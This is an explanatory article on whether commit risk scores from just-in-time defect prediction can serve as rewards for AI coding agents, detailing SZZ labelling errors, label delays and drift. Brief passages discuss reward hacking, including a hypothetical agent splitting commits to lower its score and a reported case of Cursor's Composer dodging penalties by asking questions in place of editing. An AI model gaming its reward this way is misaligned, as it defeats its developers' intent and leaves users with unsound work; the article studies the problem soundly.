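# Just-in-time defect prediction as a surrogate for delayed defect labels

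## What is a commit risk score, and why use one as a reward?

Just-in-time (JIT) defect prediction estimates, when a programmer submits a commit, how likely that commit is to introduce a defect. A commit is one recorded set of edits to a code base. A JIT model takes the commit as input, usually with some history of the files and the author, and outputs a risk score. A higher score means a higher estimated likelihood of a defect.

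The idea dates from 2000, when Mockus and Weiss at Bell Labs estimated the risk of change requests to the software of a telephone switch. In 2013 Kamei, Shihab and colleagues named the practice in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* and tested it on more than 250,000 changes from eleven projects. They wanted to direct human review. A warning at submission reaches the developer while the reasons for the change are still fresh, whereas a warning from a model that flags whole files may come a year later.

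The researchers who did that early work did not intend to train anything on the score. AI coding agents (language models that edit code and run commands on their own) learn from rewards, but whether their code was sound becomes known too late to use as one. The risk score is now worth considering as a reward because it is available immediately.

### One commit, from submission to fix

Kamei and colleagues use "defect" to mean a fault in the source code, whether or not anyone has run into it yet. A fix is a later commit that removes the fault. A revert undoes an earlier commit, and teams use it when something breaks soon after a change and nobody wants to diagnose the problem under pressure. A commit is defect-inducing if it introduced a fault that a later commit had to fix, and clean otherwise.

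In an invented example, a developer at an online magazine submits a commit on 3 March that changes how the billing code calculates refunds on annual subscriptions. It adds 40 lines across three files. The tests pass, a colleague approves it, and the team merges it that afternoon. One of the new lines divides by the number of full months left on the subscription. When a customer cancels in the last month, that number is zero and the program crashes. Few people cancel that late, and most who hit the error give up, so the first defect report comes on 5 August. Two days later another developer submits a fix that rewrites the faulty line.

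The commit of 3 March can get its label only now. Labels usually come from SZZ, an algorithm that traces the lines changed by a fix back to the commits that last wrote them. The record showed nothing wrong for 157 days, so anyone labeling commits in June would have labeled this one good. Researchers call the delay between a commit and its label verification latency.

### Measuring how good a score is

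Suppose a model gives each of 100 commits one of four scores, and enough time has passed to know whether each commit introduced a defect.

| Risk score | Commits | Defect-inducing | Clean | Share defect-inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Suppose 20 of 100 commits are defect-inducing. A team flags every commit scoring above 0.5, which comes to 30 commits, 12 of them defect-inducing. Precision is the share of flagged commits that are defect-inducing, here 12 out of 30, or 40%. Recall is the share of defect-inducing commits that the team flagged, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Accuracy, the share of all commits that the model classified correctly, is a poor guide when defects are rare. Here it is 74%, but a model that flagged nothing would get 80%.

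Precision and recall change with the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defect-inducing commit scores above a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The defect-inducing commit has the higher score in 1,056 of them and the same score in 328, so the AUC is (1,056 + 328/2) / 1,600, or about 0.76.

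Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If this model were calibrated, 80% of the commits it scored 0.8 would have introduced defects, but only 60% did. Averaging the gap over the four rows, weighted by the number of commits in each, gives an expected calibration error of 13 percentage points. An error of that size would be unremarkable, since Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, measured errors between 2% and 35% across three published JIT models. A model can rank commits well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score in the table would change the calibration but not the AUC, because the commits would stay in the same order.

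Moderate accuracy was good enough for the original purpose. The open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied averaged 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 were defect-inducing. With a precision of 37% and a recall of 67%, their model would flag about 3.4 changes a day, 2.1 of them wrongly. Two unnecessary reviews a day is little extra work for catching two thirds of the defects. During training, however, no reviewer dismisses false alarms, and every score affects the agent's next update whether it is right or wrong.

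AUC also pools commits from different tasks, so a model can reach a respectable value just by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. That ability doesn't help in the many training methods that compare several attempts at the same task.

### How a coding agent learns, and why the date of the reward matters

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times and receives a number, the reward, for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make actions that led to high rewards more likely and those that led to low rewards less likely. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for choosing the next action, and each adjustment is a policy update. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen et al., 2026) calls one complete attempt a rollout. A coding agent's rollout might include reading files, editing them and running commands, and it ends in a patch, a list of added and deleted lines. The patch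 becomes a commit once someone records it in the code base.

The usual reward comes from tests. In a typical training set-up, *Li²SAO* (2026) applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the repository, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every test that the task required the agent to repair now passes and no previously passing test has broken, and 0 otherwise. Even this reward takes a lot of computation. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), each reward required booting an isolated environment and running a test suite after tens to hundreds of agent actions. A test reward also misses any defect that the tests don't cover. The billing commit of 3 March passed all of its tests, so an agent that had written it would have received a reward of 1.

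Rewards can also come from users. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. A policy that maximizes this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%, without anyone having to program that rule.

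Each policy update requires attempts generated by the current policy, so earlier attempts are out of date after every update. Cursor's engineers therefore try to shorten the loop, and for Tab they reduced it to between one and a half and two hours per step. For Cursor's coding agent, Composer, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that new versions come out as often as every five hours, trained on user reactions, most of which arrive within an hour of the edit. They warn that training on an older model's data makes it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

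Defect labels arrive too late for a model that is updated every five hours. If Composer had written the billing commit, the label would have arrived about 750 versions later. It would also have been a single bit for 40 lines of code and all the decisions behind them. Most commits never get a label. If no defect has been reported after five months, the code could be sound, or perhaps nobody has yet cancelled in the last month.

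*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) points out that the harm from delay depends on the number of decisions made without feedback, so calendar time is not quite the right measure. An agent that writes thousands of commits a day builds up a lot of unexamined work in five months.

### Putting a prediction in place of the outcome

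Old labels can't usefully update today's agent, but they can train a predictor. The proposal is to fit a JIT model on past commits whose outcomes are known, score each new commit as soon as the agent produces it, and reward the agent for a low score. Let y be 1 if the commit turns out to be defect-inducing and 0 if not, and let s be its risk score. Training pushes down the average of s as a surrogate for the average of y, which is what the designers want to reduce.

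A surrogate is a quantity measured early and used in place of a later outcome. Mann and colleagues consider a bookshop that wants to recommend ebooks customers will finish within 90 days. It could wait 90 days to learn about each new title, or look at how far readers have got after one day. If a forecaster ignores this early signal, its accumulated excess error can grow with the delay multiplied by the number of titles. If it uses the signal, the error grows with the delay plus the number of titles, provided the signal captures everything about the title that matters for the outcome.

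The analogy with commits is weaker than it seems. When a customer reads a third of a book in a day, the shop has already observed part of the outcome it wants to predict. A risk score includes no such observation, because the model computes it before anyone has seriously used the code. The score can add only what the model learned from earlier commits.

A more closely related example uses a stand-in reward to avoid a much shorter wait. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped a coding agent partway through each attempt, had a language model grade the unfinished work against a checklist, and trained the agent on that grade instead of the eventual test result. When two attempts at the same task had different test rewards, the grades ranked them correctly only about 60 to 65% of the time. The agent nevertheless solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, against 49.7% for one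 trained on complete attempts, and training used 52.7% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). This is decent evidence that an agent can learn from a mediocre early signal. But the team had built its checklists from attempts with known test results, and could run the tests at any time to check whether the grades were still reliable. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of check for any stand-in reward, but with defects the check takes months.

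### A good predictor can be a poor target

A drug for irregular heartbeats showed how a surrogate can mislead. Patients with ventricular arrhythmias die of heart disease more often, so suppressing the arrhythmias looked like a fair surrogate for preventing deaths. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the drug suppressed the arrhythmias and was approved, but follow-up trials then linked it to significantly more cardiac deaths. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can arise when the treatment affects the outcome without going through the surrogate, or when a third factor drives both the surrogate and the outcome. Correlation is therefore not enough under the standard that *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* sets out for regulators. The treatment's effect on the surrogate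 must also fully capture its effect on the outcome.

Experience at internet companies is more reassuring. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 experts, mostly from large online platforms, who largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. At Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The exceptions mostly involve quality. When Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. It is doubtful how far the 95% figure applies to commit risk scores, because Netflix compared early and later readings of the same measure, and a risk score is not an early reading of defects.

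In reinforcement learning, the corresponding term is proxy reward, the reward an agent trains on when it differs from what its designers want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces. It defines reward hacking as optimizing a policy for the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy earned. In its traffic simulator example, average speed is a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but a policy trained to raise average speed found ways to do so that left commuters worse off. Reward hacking can occur even when the initial correlation is strong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports it in environments where proxy and true reward were clearly positively correlated.

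For a risk score, the base policy is the group of developers who wrote the commits in the training data, and the score's precision and AUC describe only that group. Large commits are more often defect-inducing, partly because hard tasks need a lot of code and often go wrong, so a model can predict well from size alone. An agent that learns to split the billing change into four ten-line commits might earn four low scores, but the program would still crash on the division by zero in the last month of a subscription.

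Composer avoided penalties in a related way. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate of edits in their monitoring and changed the reward.

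## How does a commit get a defect label, and how often is the label wrong?

A JIT model learns from thousands of old commits, each labeled defect-inducing or clean. People rarely assign these labels by hand. Most come from SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. SZZ traces backward from fixes to the commits that induced the defects, and every commit it doesn't reach counts as clean, so "clean" means only that nobody has yet traced a defect to that commit.

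### From a fix back to the commit at fault

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with SZZ and features*, describe the algorithm in two stages. The first finds fixing commits. SZZ searches commit messages for numbers and looks each number up in the project's bug tracker, the database where users and developers file problem reports (issues). Then it makes four checks:

- The team marked the issue as fixed at some point.
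- The commit's author was the person assigned to the issue.
- The commit message repeats the issue's title or description.
- The issue has one of the changed files attached.

A commit counts as a fix if it passes two checks. One check is enough if the commit message also contains a word like "bug" or "fix", or a number that is plainly an issue number, as in "Bug #111". Some data sets don't use the issue tracker and rely only on keywords in the message.

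The second stage looks up which commit last wrote each line that the fix changed or deleted, using `git blame` in Git repositories. SZZ labels that commit defect-inducing if it predates the defect report. A later commit can't have caused the reported failure, so SZZ drops it unless it was an attempted fix or SZZ has already traced a different defect to it.

### Ten lines of billing code

The invented billing commit of 3 March shows how the second stage works. Here is the refund function just before the fix of 7 August, with the date on which someone last wrote each line:

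```
line  last written  code
  1   14 January    def refund(sub, today):
  2   14 January        if sub.plan != "annual":
  3   14 January            return 0
  4   14 January        price = sub.price
  5   14 January        if sub.discounted:
  6   14 January            price = price * 0.9
  7   3 March           left = full_months(today, sub.end)
  8   3 March           fee = CANCEL_FEE / left
  9   3 March           amount = price / 12 * left - fee
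 10   14 January        return max(amount, 0)
```

The program crashes on line 8 when `left` is zero. The fix changes only that line, to `fee = CANCEL_FEE / max(left, 1)`. `git blame` returns the commit of 3 March for line 8. That commit predates the defect report of 5 August, so SZZ correctly labels it defect-inducing.

Suppose the March commit had contained `fee=CANCEL_FEE/left`, and on 10 June a colleague ran a formatting tool that put spaces around every operator. The listing would show 10 June beside line 8, so SZZ would trace the defect to the reformatting commit. The date check wouldn't help, because June also comes before August. This one fix would produce two wrong labels, marking the harmless June commit as defect-inducing and the March commit as clean.

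Many programmers would instead have left line 8 alone and fixed the bug by inserting two lines above it that return early when `left` is zero. `git blame` can't trace lines that did not exist before the fix, so SZZ would find no commit, and the March commit would again count as clean.

### What the variants ignore, and whether it helps

Researchers have spent two decades revising the second stage. The original algorithm is now called B-SZZ, for basic. AG-SZZ ignores changes to comments, blank lines and formatting, so it would trace past the June commit to the March one. MA-SZZ also ignores commits that leave the source code unchanged, such as merges and changes to file permissions. RA-SZZ also ignores refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. If the June commit had renamed `left` to `months_left`, only RA-SZZ, of these four versions, might trace past it. Two other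 variants keep one candidate commit for each fix, the largest in L-SZZ and the most recent in R-SZZ.

For years the inventors of these variants mostly judged them by reading samples of the output from projects they didn't work on. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) used a better test, which was to compare the output with developers' own statements about which commit was at fault. Developers sometimes name that commit in the message of the fix, as in "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". The team searched 19.6 million GitHub commits for such messages, had two people check each of the 3,585 candidates, and kept the 1,930 that both accepted. They then ran nine implementations of SZZ on the 1,115 fixes written in eight common languages. Precision here is the share of blamed commits that the developer had named,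 and recall is the share of named commits that the algorithm found.

| Variant | What it ignores | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | Nothing | 39% | 69% |
| AG-SZZ | Comments, blank lines, formatting | 45% | 60% |
| MA-SZZ | The same, plus merges, branch copies and file properties | 36% | 64% |
| RA-SZZ* (80 Java fixes only) | The same as MA-SZZ, plus refactoring | 35% | 45% |
| L-SZZ | The same as MA-SZZ; keeps the largest commit | 52% | 45% |
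| R-SZZ | The same as MA-SZZ; keeps the latest commit | 66% | 57% |

RA-SZZ* is RA-SZZ with a better refactoring detector. Its poor performance surprised Rosa and colleagues, though 80 fixes is a small sample. Overall, the filters improved precision only a little. Keeping only the latest candidate helped far more, probably because most defects come from one commit, so a method that flags four must be wrong about three. Checking candidates against the report date also helped slightly, raising R-SZZ's precision from 64% to 67% on the 129 fixes with a dated issue.

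All nine implementations failed on the same 311 fixes (28%). In some, the faulty line was next to the line the fix changed. In others, an intervening revert had rewritten the line, so `git blame` returned the revert. Sometimes the added lines fixed the defect, but the fix also deleted a few irrelevant lines, and SZZ traced those.

Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that these figures may not apply to ordinary fixes, because developers who name the commit at fault may be fixing a particular kind of defect. The test also gave every implementation a confirmed fix to start from, so it measured only the second stage.

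### The ways a label goes wrong

A false positive is a clean commit that SZZ labels defect-inducing, and a false negative is a defect-inducing commit that it labels clean. Some of the main sources of error cause false positives, and others cause false negatives.

| Source of error | Direction |
|---|---|
| The fix only adds lines | False negative |
| The defect came from code that the fix did not touch | False negative, often with a false positive elsewhere |
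| The fix bundles in unrelated edits | False positive |
| The tracker lists an improvement request as a bug | False positive |
| A reformatting, refactoring or revert rewrote the faulty line before the fix | One of each |
| Something outside the code changed, such as a library or a requirement | False positive |
| Nobody found the defect, or nobody linked the fix to an issue | False negative |

Tracing fails in a sizeable minority of cases. *AgenticSZZ* (2026) examined 2,102 validated cases and found that 28% of the defect-inducing commits were not among those `git blame` returns directly, and that 14% of the cases were "blameless". *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the Linux kernel in which more than 13% of defect-inducing commits had no file in common with their fix. This can happen when a developer renames a function and forgets to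 update one of the calls to it. The fix then edits the forgotten call, whose history does not include the renaming.

Unrelated edits are even more common. Herbold and colleagues cite a manual study by Mills and colleagues, who found that about 64% of the file changes in fixing commits were not part of the fix. Nearly half of those were pure additions, which SZZ can't trace. Excluding these additions, about 34% of the changed files were wrongly treated as part of the fix, most often because they contained tests.

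SZZ mislabels commits when a defect comes from a change in the environment. For example, if an outside service starts sending dates in a new format, code that was correct when it was written will fail. Fixing it changes some lines, and SZZ labels the commits that introduced those lines as defective.

### Half of the "fixes" fix nothing

Herbold and colleagues checked the first stage in 38 Apache Software Foundation projects, all written mainly in Java. They built a reference set of 18,721 correct links between commits and bug issues. They checked 5,311 of these by hand and the rest with a simple rule that made no mistakes in a sample of 1,000. In the median project, SZZ found 85% of the correct links and added 12 wrong ones for every 100 correct ones.

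SZZ linked commits to issues much less accurately in some projects. The developers of Commons Collections often left issues unassigned, which made one of the four checks fail, and SZZ found only 19% of the links. In Parquet, commit messages referred to GitHub pull requests by number. SZZ treated these as issue numbers and produced more than four wrong links for every correct one. Another project's tracker began with a test issue, number 1, that described no real defect. Any commit with a 1 in its message could be mistaken for a fix if its author was the developer assigned to that issue.

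The bigger problem was that many issues were wrongly listed as bugs. Two researchers independently read all 11,295 linked issues that the trackers listed as bugs, and a committee of three settled the disagreements. In the median project, 42% of these issues were not bugs. Most were requests for improvements, and the rest concerned documentation, tests or something else. The opposite mistake was rare, since only 1.3% of a sample of 1,833 issues not listed as bugs turned out to be bugs. The two researchers had agreed on 77% of the issues, so part of this error rate reflects doubt about what counts as a bug, which an algorithm can't remove.

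Both problems cause errors in the list of fixes. In the median project, for every 100 commits that fixed a defect, SZZ found 87 and wrongly added 81 others. Herbold and colleagues quote Herzig and colleagues' warning that a model trained on mislabelled issues "would predict changes, not defects". If such a model's score were used as a reward, a coding agent would lose reward for writing code that the team later chose to improve.

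The audit is less conclusive about the final labels, which JIT models train on. The team had no ground truth at this scale, so they compared SZZ with a cleaned version of its own output, which was built from the validated fixes and excluded formatting, comment, test and refactoring changes. Against that baseline, SZZ found 92% of the defect-inducing commits and produced 93 false positives for every 100 correct ones. But the baseline also relies on `git blame` and shares its weaknesses. The team could test the baseline on only 20 defects whose fixes named the cause. It identified the right commit for 16 and a later edit to the same code for the other four.

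Multiplying the precision of the two stages gives a rough estimate for the whole process. About 52% of the commits that SZZ treats as fixes are fixes, and in Rosa and colleagues' test, 39% of the commits that B-SZZ traced from real fixes had introduced the defect. These figures suggest that about one in five of B-SZZ's defect-inducing labels is correct. The same calculation for recall gives 60%, which would be lower if it included defects that nobody found or reported. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the studies cover different projects and a commit that SZZ traces from a mere improvement may still contain a defect. Still, it would be hard to argue from this evidence that most of B-SZZ's defect-inducing labels are correct.

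Bug trackers also have a field for the software versions that a defect affects, which SZZ could use to narrow down when the defect was introduced. Developers had filled in this field for eleven of the 20 test defects, and only one of those entries was completely correct.

### Neural networks, language models and agents

One way to improve the second stage is to choose which lines to trace. *Identifying Root Cause of bugs by Capturing Changed Code Lines* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) represents a fix as a graph in which each added or deleted line is a node and the edges record relations such as one line using a value that another computes. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges, then ranks the deleted lines by how likely each is to be the root cause. On data from 675 fixes in 87 projects, the top-ranked line was a true root cause for 81.1% of the fixes, against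 77.9% for an earlier neural method and 71.8% for the best conventional classifier. These figures measure how often the method picks the right line, which can still lead to the wrong commit. In the billing code, for example, tracing the right line still leads to the June reformatting commit. The method also can't rank lines for a fix that deletes none.

*LLM4SZZ* (2025) uses a language model either to pick out the buggy statements to trace or to choose among candidate commits with more of the surrounding code in view. The methods of 2026 hand the investigation to an agent. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, first built SZZ-Agent, which tries the candidates from `git blame` and, if none fits, runs a binary search through the history of the changed files, checking at each step whether the defect was already there. They then found that they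 could drop both steps. Their Simple-SZZ-Agent receives every past commit to the files that the fix touched, sometimes more than a thousand, and searches them for short strings taken from the fix.

The agent can handle some fixes that only add lines. One such fix in Linux added a null-pointer check (a guard against a reference that points to nothing) for a function. The agent took the function's name from the commit message, searched for it and found the commit that introduced the function.

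*AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps `git blame` as the first step and lets the agent look elsewhere if that fails. Kondo and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code the repository and the fix and asked it to find the commit at fault, without listing candidates or suggesting a method. The agent usually listed the history first and then opened commits that looked relevant. Only 1.3% of its Git commands were `git blame`.

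The table gives precision first and recall second. The Linux results come from Risse and Böhme, who used 200 fixes. The Java results come from Kondo and colleagues, who used 79 of the fixes that Rosa's team collected.

| Method | Linux kernel | Java projects |
|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 49% / 60% | 28.0% / 65.8% |
| R-SZZ | 48% / 47% | 53.6% / 46.8% |
| LLM4SZZ | 65% / 64% | 62.2% / 59.1% |
| SZZ-Agent | 78% / 76% | 65.5% / 61.6% |
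| AgentSZZ | not tested | 73.5% / 64.1% |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 82% / 81% | 69.6% / 69.6% |
| Claude Code, no set method | not tested | 76.7% / 77.6% |

The two columns measure precision differently. Risse and Böhme calculate it for each fix and then average, so a fix for which SZZ blames twenty commits counts the same as a fix for which it blames one. Kondo and colleagues calculate it over all the blamed commits pooled. This difference probably explains why basic SZZ has a precision of 48% in Risse and Böhme's own test on Java fixes from the same source, but only 28% in Kondo's. The pooled figure matters more for training a JIT model, because every wrongly blamed commit becomes a wrong label.

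The agents' advantage seems to come from how they search. When Risse and Böhme gave LLM4SZZ the same model as their agent, its results on Linux barely changed. Memory of the training data doesn't seem to explain the advantage either. On 100 Linux fixes published after the model's training data ended, SZZ-Agent reached 81% precision and 80% recall, slightly better than on older fixes. Kondo and colleagues also removed clues to the answer from their fix messages before the test. All 79 messages named the commit at fault, and 32 also contained other clues, such as its author or date.

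They also rechecked the 22 cases in which at least one of Claude Code's three runs differed from the developer's answer. Claude Code was wrong in six, the developer had named the wrong commit in seven, and the other nine had no single right answer. In four of those nine, an earlier commit added code with a hidden flaw and a later commit added a use of that code that triggered the flaw. Either commit could be called defect-inducing, but a reward based on the label would penalize only one of them.

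After correcting four labels and removing twelve cases, Kondo and colleagues measured 93.6% precision and 94.0% recall for Claude Code. These figures are biased upward because the team looked hardest for errors where Claude Code had disagreed with the label. Where the two agreed, the team confirmed that the named commit made sense but didn't look for others. The true figure for these 79 fixes is presumably between 77% and 94%.

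Relabelling 10,000 fixes this way would cost about $1,700, at an average of 17 cents a fix, so price is no longer a reason to train on basic SZZ labels. But all of these tests started from confirmed fixes, so they didn't measure how well an agent would filter out the improvement requests that account for much of the error in the Apache projects. An agent that starts from fixes also can't find defects that nobody has fixed.

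### Labels that do not come from SZZ

Developers can themselves record which commit introduced a defect. Linux kernel developers have done so since October 2013 by adding a line that begins "Fixes:" to the message of the commit that repairs it, and Risse and Böhme used a set of 76,046 pairs of repairing and faulty commits collected from these lines. This is the best large source of labels available, though imperfect. In a Java sample, Kondo and colleagues found that developers had named the wrong commit in seven of 79 labels, an error rate of about 9% or more.

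Some companies investigate defects more formally, using manual root-cause analysis to work out how each one arose. This analysis supplied the labels for C-5, a commercial project in Kamei and colleagues' 2013 study. An investigator can trace a defect to a file that the fix never touched, or conclude that no commit caused it. But the work takes skilled people's time and begins only after someone has noticed the defect.

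Reverts need no tracing, because a revert identifies the commit it undoes. They also tend to come soon after the commit. But Rosa and colleagues note that developers often revert work that has reached a dead end, so treating every revert as evidence of a defect produces false positives. Developers rarely revert a commit when its defect surfaces late, because by then other code depends on the commit and a small repair is easier. For example, they would not have reverted the billing commit after five months to correct one line.

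Production incidents, severe faults that reach users, are the strictest source of defect labels. An incident label is based on observed harm, and the company has a strong reason to find the cause. But incidents are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from, and a commit that caused no incident may still contain many smaller defects. The refund crash would not have counted as an incident, so a model trained on incident labels would have learned from the commit of 3 March as a clean example.

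## How late do defect labels arrive, and how do models learn from late labels?

The label for the billing commit of 3 March arrived after 157 days, and delays of that length are common. In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues ran SZZ on ten GitHub projects with six to fourteen years of history and recorded the number of days between each defect-inducing commit and its fix.

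| Project | A quarter fixed within | Half fixed within | Three quarters fixed within | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 2 days | 15 | 140 | 2,078 |
| Camel | 2 | 29 | 266 | 3,346 |
| Fabric8 | 5 | 40 | 154 | 1,110 |
| Broadleaf | 5 | 43 | 286 | 2,906 |
| Nova | 20 | 97 | 268 | 2,355 |
| Neutron | 30 | 103 | 272 | 2,079 |
| NPM | 22 | 113 | 364 | 2,379 |
| JGroups | 10 | 117 | 592 | 3,821 |
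| Tomcat | 11 | 201 | 871 | 4,210 |
| Spring Integration | 75 | 417 | 1,030 | 3,542 |

Delays vary widely within a project. In Camel, a quarter of the defects were fixed within two days, and another quarter took more than 266 days. The longest delay, in Tomcat, was eleven and a half years.

The true delays are probably even longer. The data end around the close of 2017, so they include only short delays for commits from 2016 and omit defects that nobody had found by then. SZZ's errors, which waiting longer would not fix, make some recorded delays too short and others too long. If SZZ traced the refund crash to the June reformatting, it would record a delay of 58 days instead of 157. If a fix also changed an unrelated old line, SZZ would record a delay that was too long.

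Other evidence points to long delays. In *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Song and Minku cite a study of 20 Apache systems by Chen and colleagues, in which typically 33% of the defects were dormant, meaning they were introduced in one version and discovered only in a later one. In their own sample of 13 GitHub projects, Song and Minku found that delays tend to grow as a project ages. They suggest that people may scrutinize young code more closely, or that defects in a large and tangled code base take longer to fix.

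### When does a commit count as clean?

A defect-inducing label has a natural date, the day someone traces a defect to the commit. A clean label has no such date, so Cabral and colleagues set a waiting time of W days. Under their rule, one of three things happens to each commit:

- Nobody traces a defect to it within W days. It becomes a clean training example on day W.
- Someone traces a defect to it before day W. It becomes a defect-inducing example that same day.
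- Someone traces a defect to it after day W. By then it is already in the training data as clean, and it now enters again as defect-inducing.

With a waiting time of 90 days, the billing commit would have become a clean example on 1 June and a defect-inducing one on 7 August. With a waiting time of a year, it would have received only the correct label, defect-inducing, on 7 August.

The correction doesn't fully undo the mistake, because many of these models learn from each example as it arrives without storing it, and can't reverse the first update. The billing commit would count as evidence both that such code is safe and that it is risky.

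A short wait for labels can make a defective commit look clean, but not the reverse. Researchers call this one-sided label noise.

### Waiting 15, 90 or 365 days

Nova, a component of the OpenStack cloud software, illustrates the choice of W. About 25% of its 48,938 commits were defect-inducing. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 commits are defect-inducing and that the delays follow Nova's row in the table above.

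| Waiting time | Defective commits first labelled clean | Share of clean labels that are wrong | Commits made since the newest clean example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | At least 188 of 250 | At least 20% | About 270 |
| 90 days | About 130 of 250 | About 15% | About 1,600 |
| 365 days | At most 62 of 250 | At most 8% | About 6,600 |

The 90-day row interpolates between Nova's quartiles, and the last column uses the project's average of 18 commits a day. With a 15-day wait, more than three quarters of the defective commits enter the training data as clean because their defects haven't been found yet. A one-year wait prevents most of these errors, but the newest clean example is then a year old. Other projects would need different waits. In Brackets, 15 days is enough to find half of the defects, while more than half of those in Spring Integration take over a year to find.

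The waiting time W affects only the age of the clean examples. A defect-inducing example arrives when someone finds the defect, and half of Nova's are at least 97 days old by then, however short the wait. With a 15-day wait, a model therefore learns from clean changes that are about two weeks old and defect-inducing changes that are often months old. Some of the differences between the two groups may be unrelated to defects.

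Cabral and colleagues chose a waiting time of 90 days. In eight of their ten projects, the median delay was below or not far above 90 days, so about half of the defective commits would get the right label the first time. They also wanted recent training data, since McIntosh and Kamei had advised training on commits from the last 90 days. But Song and Minku point out that this advice implies a wait well below 90 days, because otherwise every clean example is too old by the time it arrives.

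### Why old commits mislead

The advice to use recent commits is based on concept drift, which here means any change over time in how often commits introduce defects, what kinds of commits developers make, or which kinds are risky. McIntosh and Kamei studied 37,524 changes to two systems, Qt and OpenStack. *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction*, by Cabral and Minku, reports that models in that study lost a large part of their accuracy after a year and that the importance of most groups of input features fluctuated.

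The defect rate alone can change substantially over time. In Camel, the share of new labels that were defect-inducing fell from around 40% to below 10%. In Fabric8, it jumped at two points that coincided with major refactorings. Some of Camel's decline may be an artefact of label delay, since Cabral and colleagues note that people may have found defects faster in the project's early years.

Cabral and Minku also tracked individual rules in models they had trained on Camel and Tomcat. One Camel rule flagged commits that touched at least two directories and came from authors below a certain level of experience, among other conditions. It was based on 119 past commits, of which 47 were defect-inducing, about twice the project's usual rate. For a while few new commits matched the rule. Shortly after the researchers stopped updating it to see whether it still held, 200 commits matched it in a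 single quarter, and 167 of them were clean.

The Tomcat rule shows the effect of late labels more directly. It was based on 120 commits, 117 of which induced defects. Soon after the model formed the rule, developers almost stopped making commits that matched it, but people kept finding defects in the old ones. The late labels from these defects strengthened the rule for more than five years. When matching commits reappeared in large numbers, 95 out of 111 were clean.

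Cabral and Minku chose these two cases because the models' accuracy had collapsed at those points, so they are weak evidence of how often drift lowers accuracy this much, but they do show why a long wait slows recovery. The first clean labels for Camel's 200 commits would have arrived only after a 90-day wait, and until then there would have been almost no evidence that the model's rule was wrong. A coding agent would probably cause faster drift than a human team, since its behavior can change with every policy update.

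### Does the waiting time distort accuracy figures?

A team that uses a JIT model has to rely on the same late labels to check whether the model still works. Song and Minku tested how reliable such monitoring is. For the first 5,000 commits of each of their 13 projects, they compared the accuracy a team would have estimated at the time with the accuracy under the final labels. To make sure that the labels were final, they excluded commits more recent than the time it took for 99% of the known defects to surface.

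They measured accuracy by G-mean, the square root of the product of recall on defect-inducing commits and recall on clean ones. Flipping a coin for each commit gives 0.5. The hypothetical model that caught 60% of defect-inducing commits and passed 77.5% of clean ones would get 0.68.

At a 15-day wait, about half of the defective commits in these projects were still labeled clean, but this mattered surprisingly little for monitoring. Differences in label noise changed the reliability of the estimates by a median of 0.4 percentage points and by at most about 3. Staleness did more harm, making estimates with a 90-day wait less accurate than those with a 15-day wait by a median of 3.7 points. In Visual Studio Code, the choice of wait made a difference of up to about 25 points. An estimate with a 90-day wait reflects the model's performance on commits from three months ago, and a JIT model's accuracy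 can fall a lot in that time.

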